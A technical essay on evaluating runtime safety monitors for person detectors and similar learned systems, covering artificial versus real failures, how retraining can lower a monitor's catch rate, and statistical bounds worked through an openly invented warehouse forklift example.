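Their model leaves out false alarms and treats the checker as fixed. Assuming a fixed checker is too generous for an activation monitor, because retraining the detector changes the internal values that the monitor reads, so *C*(*x*) can change too.

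### Stronger radiation and injected bugs

Provoked failures sometimes give the right figure. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer that cosmic rays occasionally disturb. Engineers can expose it to much stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to think the proportion the checker can catch has changed. The argument fails if a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. Engineers can check for this by comparing the time between faults with the computer's response time.

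Popov and Strigini's unfavourable case is a program into which testers insert bugs. The program already has its own bugs, and the share of inserted bugs that the checker catches may have no relation to the share of real bugs it catches. Testers often concede this but still trust the method to rank competing products. Popov and Strigini reject that too, because the best product could do worst with inserted bugs. They accept the method for debugging and as a minimum standard that any competent product should meet.

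For a person detector, the closest equivalent to stronger radiation is more normal traffic. A site could pay people to walk the usual routes with the usual loads, so that a camera records 2,000 encounters a day instead of 500. This also has a limit, because people in a crowded hall hide one another from the camera more often. Most other ways of provoking misses are closer to inserting bugs.

### Blurred images, simulators and stand-in detectors

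Few studies test the same monitors on both provoked and unprovoked errors. Dario and colleagues did so with their runway detector, which made an error on about 20 percent of 2,212 ordinary test images. They then added blur, fog, noise or brightness to copies of these images. One of their monitors compares four statistics of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The other, an activation monitor, checks whether the network's values for each detected box lie in the ranges recorded for correct detections. The rates below are calculated from the published proportions. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled images that the monitor flags.

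| Test images | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: false alarms | Activations: errors caught | Activations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light frosted blur | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Light fog | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Strong brightness | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Light noise | 100% | almost 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

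On ordinary images, the monitor based on image statistics is barely better than random alarms, while the activation monitor catches more than twice as many errors as random alarms would at the same false-alarm rate. An evaluator who tested only on noisy images and looked only at catch rates would see 100 percent for the image-statistics monitor and 6 or 12 percent for the activation monitor, and would pick the wrong one. The image-statistics monitor catches every error on noisy images because it flags nearly all of those images. The activation monitor probably does poorly on them because it examines only detected boxes, and noise can leave the detector with none.

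Dario and colleagues consider the many rejections acceptable because such degradations are rare in practice. The errors they count include false detections and badly placed boxes as well as missed runways. Even the ordinary images are computer-generated, so the study compares provoked errors with unprovoked ones rather than artificial images with real ones.

Blurring or darkening an image usually changes all of it, which gives a whole-image monitor plenty to detect, but a worker crouching behind a pallet changes very little of it. That difference alone is a good reason to distrust a catch rate measured on blurred or darkened images.

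*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), by contrast, argues that artificial degradations are a reliable proxy for real conditions, so researchers needn't photograph bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests this on networks that label every pixel, and finds a correlation of 0.78 to 0.86 between their class-averaged accuracy under artificial degradations and in real adverse conditions. Networks that cope well with one tend to cope well with the other, which supports using degraded images to choose a detector. But two networks with the same accuracy can make different errors, and the catch rate depends on which errors they make.

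In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) trained a monitor for a person detector on photographs with 17 kinds of artificial degradation. The monitor estimates what share of people the detector finds under current conditions, rather than flagging individual misses. The main limitation they name is that artificial degradations cannot represent every change in conditions that occurs in use.

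Simulated images differ more from real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences in the appearance of objects, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of scenes. Detectors trained on rendered images often do much worse on real ones. These differences can distort a monitor test in two ways. The detector may miss a rendered worker because the clothing looks unnatural, which would never cause a miss on site. The monitor may then raise an alarm because the whole image looks unnatural, and the evaluator would count that as a catch.

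A weaker detector can supply real images of real misses, but the stronger detector would find many of the people missed. Another option is to keep the stronger detector and raise its confidence threshold until it misses enough people. Each extra miss then has a candidate box just below the new threshold, which is the evidence a confidence monitor relies on, but the misses that matter on site may have no such box.

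Artificial failures can still be useful for training a monitor. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered successful robot runs to create failures and trained a failure detector on them, which then achieved the best results to date on three real-world benchmarks. Training a monitor on artificial failures and measuring it on real-world data is sensible for person detectors too.

### Checking whether artificial misses resemble real ones

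The most direct check is to compare the monitor's catch rate on artificial misses with its catch rate on a few dozen real ones. Suppose it catches 90 percent of a large artificial set but only 23 of 30 real misses. Its true catch rate on real misses is then probably below 90 percent, because a monitor with a true rate of 90 percent would catch 23 or fewer out of 30 less than 3 percent of the time.

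A small sample of real misses can refute the catch rate measured on artificial misses much more easily than confirm it. If the true catch rate on real misses were 60 percent, this check would detect the difference about 98 percent of the time. If it were 80 percent, the check would detect the difference only about 39 percent of the time, even though the monitor would fail to catch twice as many misses as the artificial set suggests.

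Catch rates on artificial and real misses can also be similar only because of where the threshold was set. The evaluator should therefore compare the monitor's scores on the two sets as well as the catch rates. If the artificial misses score far above the threshold and the real ones only just reach it, the monitor could stop catching most of the real ones after a slight change in conditions. The evaluator should also compare the recorded mechanisms of the misses, because equal catch rates are weak evidence of a match if artificial and real misses mostly arise at different steps in the detector.

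Where several monitors are available, the evaluator can check whether real and artificial misses rank them in the same order. Dario and colleagues' monitors would fail this check. *FailBench* (2026) allows a similar comparison among models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. Most of its 1,176 failed attempts happened naturally, but it retains some planned and synthetic failures to measure whether arranged failures behave differently.

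Popov and Strigini call for more research that compares predictions from injected faults with the corresponding figures from real operation. They note that methods with wrong assumptions are often accurate enough for some class of problems, but only such comparisons can show which class.

### Moving to a new site

A new site changes how often each situation occurs and may add situations that the test never covered. It isn't always obvious which changes matter. Becker and colleagues ran one unchanged detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and compared how its recall, precision and false detections varied with the confidence threshold under different conditions. A larger distance in the table means the detector's behaviour changed more. The last column gives the largest distance between two samples from the same conditions, which measures noise.

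| Change in conditions, for detecting vehicles | Distance | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day to overcast, rainy or snowy day | 0.41–0.50 | 0.44 |
| Clear day to clear, rainy or snowy night | 1.77–2.36 | 0.44 |
| City street to residential street, by day | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| City street to highway, by day | 1.14 | 0.29 |

Rain and snow by day made hardly any difference to the vehicle detector's behaviour, but moving from a city street to a highway in daylight did. Part of that difference comes from the size and number of vehicles in view rather than from image quality. The weather comparison was exploratory, and none of these figures measures a monitor's catch rate. Still, they suggest that moving to a hall with a different layout and viewing distance could matter more than moving to one with worse weather at its doors.

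Becker and colleagues also trained monitors on these natural conditions and tested them on people. The monitor estimated the detector's behaviour better than a fixed average did when results were averaged over the three conditions with enough people, but worse in city streets at night. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the results don't show that a monitor would transfer to another.

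A monitor can also score well by recognizing the conditions in which errors are common. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found this in monitors that predict errors in a car's planned path. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor given only the driving command has an AUROC of 0.795. The high scores largely reflect the difference between turning and driving straight, and provide little evidence of whether a monitor can tell bad turns from good ones.

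The equivalent in a hall would be a monitor that has learned to recognize the loading bay, where most of the misses happen. At a second site made up entirely of loading bays, it would raise alarms all day or, with a less sensitive threshold, never raise one. An evaluator can detect this before moving the monitor by computing the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each area, shift and lighting condition. If the two rates are nearly equal within every condition, the monitor is recognizing the conditions rather than the misses.

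At a new site, the old threshold may no longer be suitable even if the monitor still ranks failures well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that the robot monitor whose false-alarm rate reached five times its target on held-out tasks still ranked failures well. The evaluator therefore has to reset the threshold before measuring the catch rate, as after retraining.

### A better driver with a less effective monitor

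Retraining is the least intuitive case, because we expect a better detector to make everything safer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network drives the car, and a separate monitor with no learned parts uses lidar to track obstacles ahead and brakes if one is too close for the car's speed.

The team saved the driving network at five stages of its training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed every run with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the dangerous situation.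 The monitor's coverage is the share of the original crashes that it prevented.

| Training stage (lowest traffic level) | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crash rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, but coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, so the car with its monitor became slightly less safe. The effect was larger with twice as many vehicles on the road. The stage 5 network alone then crashed 26 percent less often than the stage 2 network, but with the monitor it crashed 18 percent more often. The stage 5 network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could have handled, and a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard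 for the monitor.

If an assessor had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 percent too low. Measuring coverage on a weak stand-in detector could lead to the same kind of error, since stage 2 is in effect a weaker stand-in for stage 5.

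How far the catch rate can fall before retraining does harm follows from simple arithmetic. If *M* is the rate of misses, retraining reduces the number of uncaught misses only if

*C*(new) > 1 − (1 − *C*(old)) × *M*(old) / *M*(new)

For the car at the lowest traffic level, the limit is 1 − 0.24 × 0.50 / 0.29, or 0.586, just above the measured coverage of 0.57. If a monitor catches 90 percent of a detector's misses and those misses then halve, its catch rate can fall to 80 percent without increasing the number of uncaught misses.

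Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to any real vehicle. The simulated car was immature and still crashed far too often at the end of the study. In their method, the monitor can also prevent crashes but never cause one, although hard braking on a real road can cause a rear-end collision. They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, not as evidence of how common it is. That is enough to rule out a safety argument that relies on constant coverage.

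### Fewer failures that are harder to see

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of change in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* and showed where it came from. They studied a judge of robot tasks, not a person detector. A simulated robot arm has to place a cube in a tray, and the judge, a vision-language model, decides from the final image whether the arm succeeded. In one type of failure, a hover, the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray's floor. A miss here is a hover that the judge accepts as a success.

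The arm's controller learned only from attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful, so it could not learn to fool the judge. The team compared it with an untrained controller, running each with 20 random seeds and 500 attempts per seed.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
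| Accepted hovers per attempt | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |

The judge's catch rate for hovers fell from 69 to 50 percent, and the 95 percent interval for that drop is 9.7 to 28.1 percentage points. Over the same change, undetected hovers per attempt fell by more than four fifths. Unlike the simulated car, this system became safer overall, because failures became rarer much faster than they became harder to detect.

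The last row of the table explains most of the change. The camera looks from low in front, so the tray's rim can hide the gap beneath a cube that hovers below the rim. The judge accepted 86 percent of the untrained controller's low hovers and 6 percent of its high ones. For the trained controller, the shares were 90 and 5 percent. At the untrained controller's rates, the judge would have accepted 48 percent of the trained controller's hovers. It actually accepted 49 percent, pooled over seeds. As in Popov and Strigini's average, the overall share changed mainly because the mix of failures changed, while the judge's rate at each height stayed nearly the same.

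An earlier test by the same team missed this blind spot. Its deliberately produced failures included hovers, but for this tray and camera they were all above the rim, and the judge accepted none of the failures. The team later placed cubes above and below the rim in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 high hovers but 148 of the 160 low ones.

The training procedure may have contributed to the effect. The controller used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release lower also lowered the remaining hovers. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, raised the accepted share to 41 percent. A neural controller might behave differently. The main result also comes from one judge, one task and one camera view, and Guan and colleagues designed the final protocol after seeing earlier results. They acknowledge these limits.

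Person detectors could plausibly follow the same pattern. Developers train them on the misses they know about, and a monitor's alarms are a convenient way to find misses. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common industrial practice of storing frames during operation for later labelling and retraining, and expect that retraining on the frames a monitor flags will improve safety in the long run. That expectation is reasonable, but such retraining mainly removes misses that the monitor already catches. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 misses and retraining eliminates half of those 80 and none of the others, the catch rate falls from 80 to 67 percent. People are no less safe than before, but only slightly safer, because the 20 uncaught misses remain. To reduce those, developers need examples from frames in which the monitor raised no alarm.

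Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on the monitor's alerts would make coverage fall further. Retraining can also create new misses. Popov and Strigini point out that a change to the primary system (here, the detector) is certain to be harmless only if the system still handles every input it used to handle correctly. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this.

### When and how to measure again

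Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the whole system needs a new quantitative assessment every time the learned component changes. For a person detector, such changes include new weights, a new confidence threshold and a new camera or lens. The system also needs reassessment after a move to another hall or a major change in the lighting, layout or work clothing. The old catch rate can still help in planning the next test, but it can't support a claim about the changed system.

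This is slow. In the earlier example of a hall with 500 encounters a day and one miss in 10,000, random sampling takes about 19 months to collect even the 29 misses needed to claim a 90 percent catch rate. A team that retrains its detector every month would never have a valid figure from ordinary operation. It can release fewer versions, or rely on staged and searched misses and accept weaker evidence.

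Labelled recordings make retesting less work, because the evaluator can run a new detector and its monitor on old footage. The recordings should include encounters in which the old detector found the person, because the new one may miss some of those people. Suppose the test set consists of 300 people the old detector missed, and the new one still misses 60 of them. The set can't contain anyone whom the old detector found and the new one misses, so a monitor could catch all 60 and fail on every new miss without the test revealing it.

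If the monitor's catch rate within each group of misses stays the same, the evaluator can also estimate the new overall rate by changing the groups' weights. In the tray experiment, weighting high and low hovers separately would have predicted the judge's performance almost exactly, but combining them into one group would have hidden the change.

Guan and colleagues recommend keeping probes near the boundary between success and failure. In the hall, a worker could crouch behind a stack of pallets that hides 40, 50, 60, 70 and then 80 percent of the body. Suppose the old detector misses the worker from 50 percent onwards, and a motion-based monitor raises an alarm at 50 and 60 percent but not at 70 or 80. The monitor then catches half of the misses. If the retrained detector misses the worker only from 70 percent onwards, the monitor catches none of its misses, although the worker is in no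 more danger than before at any position. If the series had stopped at 60 percent, the monitor would have caught every miss in the first test, and the second test would have contained no misses.

Repeating the same probes after every change shows where the detector and the monitor fail together. Their results belong in a separate section, because the probes contain far more borderline cases than an ordinary shift and would distort the catch rate. The probes also can't reveal a cause of misses that nobody thought to stage.

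The results should give both the catch rate and the frequency of uncaught misses. In the fogged-lens example, suppose retraining cuts the detector's miss rate in fog from 4 to 0.4 percent and changes nothing else.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 100,000 encounters | 580 | 220 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 50% |
| Uncaught misses per 100,000 encounters | 128 | 110 |

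Retraining cut misses by 62 percent but uncaught misses by only 14 percent, so the number of misses alone would overstate the reduction in danger. The catch rate alone would wrongly suggest that retraining had made the system worse. Applying the old catch rate to the retrained detector would predict 49 uncaught misses instead of 110. Guan and colleagues also ask for the underlying counts and a description of the failures sampled. For a person detector, the record should also include the versions of the detector and the monitor, the threshold and the site, so that a later reader can tell whether the figure still applies.

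## From the catch rate to a claim about the whole system

A catch rate of 90 percent is little comfort if the detector misses somebody every hour. What matters for safety is the rate of uncaught misses, and there are two ways to find it. An evaluator can count the uncaught misses directly and divide by the number of encounters, or multiply the detector's miss rate *M* by the share of misses that the monitor lets through:

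*U* = *M* × (1 − *C*)

### When to count and when to multiply

Counting requires a record of ordinary operation in which a reference channel covered every encounter, or a random sample of them. In slides on assessing such systems, Strigini (2021) calls such a count "proof of the pudding" evidence because it tests the whole system at once, but he warns that a car maker may be unable to afford the hundreds of millions of miles it could take. Dario and colleagues counted this way with their runway images and found that a pair of monitors reduced the share of images with an unflagged error from 20.2 to 12.7 percent, but raised many false alarms.

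Multiplying is useful when the misses come from staged trials or a search, because such misses can supply *C* but not *M*. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), for example, a detector missed 87.3 percent of the pedestrians in frames selected for their risk. Those frames are a good source of misses, but that percentage doesn't show how often the detector misses people on an ordinary drive.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the multiplication for a car that has to recognize stop signs. The detector misses about 200 signs in 100,000 test images, and the monitor catches 85 of these misses, or 42.5 percent. Kläs and colleagues want 99.99 percent confidence, and at that level the test supports a catch rate of only about 30 percent. With the monitor catching 30 percent of misses, the detector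 may miss up to 0.21 percent of signs, compared with 0.15 percent without the monitor.

### The warehouse log

The following invented example uses both methods. A warehouse runs a fleet of driverless forklifts, each with a person detector and a monitor. Over six months and 20,000 operating hours, the fleet logs 400,000 encounters. Ceiling cameras and the workers' radio tags serve as the reference channel and reveal 240 dangerous misses. The evaluator froze the alarm threshold before the six months began. At that threshold, the monitor catches 216 of the misses and causes 2,000 false trips, or one every ten operating hours.

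The monitor caught 216 of 240 misses, an estimated catch rate of 90 percent. The exact lower bound at 95 percent confidence is about 86 percent. The forklifts keep meeting the same workers in the same aisles, so the misses are not fully independent. If this halves the effective sample size, the result is equivalent to 108 catches out of 120 misses, and the bound drops to about 84 percent.

The test therefore doesn't support a claim of "at least 90 percent". Even with 240 independent misses, the monitor would have had to catch 224 of them, or 93.3 percent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a still untested method for turning test results into deployment decisions, would treat the claim as unresolved rather than refuted, because the true catch rate could well be 90 percent or more. It also requires the evaluator to set the acceptance limit before the test, so the warehouse can report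 its bound of 86 percent but can't lower the requirement to 85 percent afterwards and say that the monitor passed.

The monitor let through 24 misses in 400,000 encounters, or 6 per 100,000. The exact upper bound from this direct count is about 8.4 per 100,000, which a spreadsheet gives as BETA.INV(0.95, 25, 399976). Multiplication gives the same estimate but a higher bound:

| | Estimate | Upper bound at 97.5% confidence |
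|---|---|---|
| Misses per 100,000 encounters | 60 | 68.1 |
| Share of misses that go uncaught | 10% | 14.5% |
| Uncaught misses per 100,000 encounters (product) | 6 | 9.9 |

### Why multiplying gives a higher bound

The estimates agree because the 240 misses cancel: 240/400,000 × 24/240 = 24/400,000. The bounds differ because the direct count has one uncertain number and the product has two. The product's bound allows for the test having both understated the miss rate and overstated the catch rate.

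Each factor needs a bound at 97.5 percent confidence for the product to hold at 95 percent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives the general rule that the permitted risks of error add up. Two bounds that each have a 2.5 percent risk of being wrong are both right at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not their errors are independent. Two 95 percent bounds would give a product of 9.2, but the rule would guarantee it at only 90 percent confidence. Kläs and colleagues combine two bounds at 99.99 percent and state the result at 99.99 percent, although the rule guarantees only 99.98. The difference hardly matters at that level, but doing the same at 95 percent could raise the risk of error from 5 to 10 percent.

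Most of the gap in the warehouse comes from uncertainty in the miss rate. If the miss rate were known to be exactly 60 per 100,000, the bound would be 60 × 13.8 percent, or 8.3 per 100,000. Raising the confidence for the second factor to 97.5 percent brings the bound to 8.7, and using a miss rate of 68.1 instead of 60 brings it to 9.9.

When one log supplies both factors, the direct count is therefore the better choice, and the choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the warehouse had set a limit of 10 uncaught misses per 100,000 encounters. If the encounters are independent, both bounds are below the limit. If dependence halves the effective number of both encounters and misses, the bound is about 9.7 from the direct count and 12.1 from the two factors, so the system passes only with the direct count.

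### Both factors from the same misses

The multiplication is exact as long as *C* is the catch rate for the misses that *M* counts, even if the detector and the monitor don't fail independently. The evaluator therefore has to take both figures from the same detector, site and period, or show that any difference doesn't matter. Dividing the warehouse log by area shows how wrong the result can otherwise be.

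| Area | Encounters | Misses | Caught | Uncaught per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | 360,000 | 120 | 117 (97.5%) | 0.8 |
| Loading bay | 40,000 | 120 | 99 (82.5%) | 52.5 |
| Total | 400,000 | 240 | 216 (90%) | 6 |

If an evaluator combined the miss rate from the whole warehouse with the catch rate from a test in the aisles, they would multiply 60 by 2.5 percent and get 1.5 uncaught misses per 100,000 encounters, a quarter of the actual 6. Applying the aisles' catch rate to the loading bay would give 7.5 instead of 52.5. Combining figures from different years or detector versions can cause the same error. The average of 6 also understates the risk to somebody who works in the loading bay.

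An evaluator who adds a second monitor should also count the misses that both monitors let through, instead of assuming that the monitors fail independently. Suppose the second monitor catches 80 percent of the 240 misses when tested alone, so it lets through 48. If the two monitors failed independently, both would let through 2 percent of the misses, or about five. But those 48 could include all 24 of the misses that the first monitor let through, or none of them. Srivastava gives the general limits, which in this case are 0 and 10 percent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* found correlated errors in redundant networks.

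### From encounters to operating hours

Safety targets are usually set per operating hour, so the evaluator also needs to know how often encounters happen. For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) multiplies the hourly frequency of obstacles or degraded data by the probability of an undetected miss. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the other direction, starting from a safety target and deriving a requirement for a detector of signs that mark closed parts of an airport. The detector may fail 4 times in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves that figure to get the allowed failure rate per sign.

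The forklifts have 20 encounters per operating hour. Their 24 uncaught misses in 20,000 hours amount to 1.2 per 1,000 hours, with an upper bound of 1.7. The Fraunhofer team's target for its robot arm was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 0.05 per 100,000 encounters at this traffic level. If the same target applied here, the fleet would exceed it 120 times over. (An uncaught miss is not yet an injury, since the worker may step aside. A claim about injuries needs another factor, the probability that an uncaught miss leads to one.)

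Showing by direct count that a system meets this target would take about 300,000 operating hours without an uncaught miss. Terrosi and colleagues reject the hope that estimating the two factors separately would need far less testing, because the monitor's coverage depends on the system it monitors. The warehouse also has a more basic problem, which is that separate estimation saves no time when the misses come from ordinary operation. With 12 misses per 1,000 hours, the monitor would need a catch rate of about 99.92 percent. Showing that takes about 3,600 misses, all caught, and the fleet would need 300,000 hours to produce them.

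Measuring the catch rate saves time only if the evaluator can obtain representative misses faster than they occur in normal operation. Software testers can sometimes do something equivalent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testers need about 3 billion random runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. If a mathematical proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, they can test only inputs drawn from the remaining thousandth, which reduces the number of runs to about 3 million. A warehouse can't sample its future misses. It can stage misses quickly, but then it has to show that the monitor catches them at the same rate as real ones.

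### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table recalculates the warehouse results for two changes. In the first, the reference channel fails to record ten more misses, perhaps because visitors without tags walk through a gap in the cameras' view, and the monitor raises no alarm during any of them. In the second, the site makes the alarm threshold less sensitive to halve false trips, and the monitor catches 12 fewer misses.

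| | As logged | Ten unseen misses | Less sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misses | 240 | 250 | 240 |
| Caught | 216 | 216 | 204 |
| Uncaught | 24 | 34 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 86.4% | 85% |
| Lower bound, independent misses | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| Lower bound, half the effective sample | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Uncaught per 100,000 encounters | 6 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Upper bound, direct count | 8.4 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
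| Upper bound, multiplication | 9.9 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Operating hours per false trip | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The ten unseen misses are 4 percent of the total, but they raise the uncaught rate by 42 percent, to 8.5 per 100,000 encounters, just above the original upper bound of 8.4. That bound accounts for chance variation in the misses that were found, but not for misses the reference channel failed to record. Kläs and colleagues allow for this kind of error by making the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a failure, and adding the rate of wrong labels to the failure rate. In their stop-sign example, which has no monitor, wrong labels on 0.1 percent of the images reduce the number of failures the test can tolerate from 148 to 63. In the warehouse, ten wrong labels in 400,000 encounters add 2.5 per 100,000 to the original rate of 6.

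The evaluator can also look for unseen misses by having people re-examine a random sample of the encounters without an alarm. If those encounters contain ten unseen misses, a sample of 26 percent has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewers would have to watch more than 100,000 encounters, and they would need a view that the original reference channel lacked.

The less sensitive threshold prevents 1,000 false trips in six months but leaves 12 more misses uncaught. The site has to decide whether that is a good exchange, and reporting only the false trips would hide the added misses. The evaluator can't find the 12 lost catches just by replaying the old log, because the alarm stopped the forklift in the original run and nobody saw what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle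 Software*, recommend reconstructing the missing course of events from data recorded before the intervention. They caution that the result depends on the model used and may not be definitive.

A third change accounts for future conditions that the test never covered. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 will take place in such conditions, for example under emergency lighting after a power cut. Kläs and colleagues count every such encounter as a failure because no test can represent it. That would add 10 per 100,000 and raise the estimated uncaught rate from 6 to about 16 per 100,000. The assumption is harsh, but it shows that rare conditions can add more to the estimate than everything the evaluator measured.

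### What the report must state

An assessor can check these calculations only if the report gives the numbers behind them. Published guidance on AI safety includes ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which Salako and Muhammad describe as a framework for safety claims about AI-based systems in vehicles. More is in preparation, including part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which gives application examples for functional safety and AI. The comment period on a draft of it closed in April 2026. Medicine already has a usable model in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, by Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025). Its checklist requires authors, among other things, to say whether they set the cut-off in advance, to say whether the people judging the true condition knew the test result, and to give a cross-table of the test results against the reference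 results.

The report should give the alarm threshold and the data used to set it, as Zimmermann and colleagues do for their threshold of 0.843. It should also count uncaught misses and false trips separately. Salako and Muhammad show that logging decisions only as "correct" or "wrong" can lead to optimistic claims, even with a statistical method designed to be conservative. In one of their calculations, a classifier makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring confidence then takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the analysis distinguishes the two kinds of error, roughly a thousand times as many as if it combines them. Salako and Muhammad also recommend logging the software version and operating conditions with each decision, and setting the rule for what counts as the correct answer in advance, independently of the monitor's score.

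The table below lists what the report should contain, with invented entries for the warehouse.

| Item | Warehouse entry |
|---|---|
| Definitions | A dangerous miss is an undetected person in the forklift's stopping zone for at least one second. A catch is an alarm that stops the forklift within that second. The unit is the encounter. |
| Versions | Detector 3.1 with a confidence threshold of 0.5; monitor 1.4; camera and lens models |
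| Alarm threshold and its data | 0.62, set on 200 hours of recordings from February and frozen on 1 March |
| False-trip rate | 2,000 in 20,000 operating hours, counted after the stop and restart logic |
| Misses by stratum | Aisles: 117 of 120 caught in 360,000 encounters. Loading bay: 99 of 120 caught in 40,000 encounters. |
| How the misses were found | Comparison of every encounter with ceiling cameras and radio tags; two reviewers for each suspected miss, neither of whom could see the alarms; size and result of the re-examined sample |
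| Bounds and methods | Catch rate at least 86% (exact, one-sided, 95%), or 84% with half the effective sample; at most 8.4 uncaught misses per 100,000 encounters by direct count, or 9.7 with half the effective sample |
| Who ran the test | A separate safety department, with no part in developing the detector or monitor |
| Conditions of validity | This warehouse, March to August, normal lighting; a new test after any change to the detector, monitor, threshold, cameras or layout |
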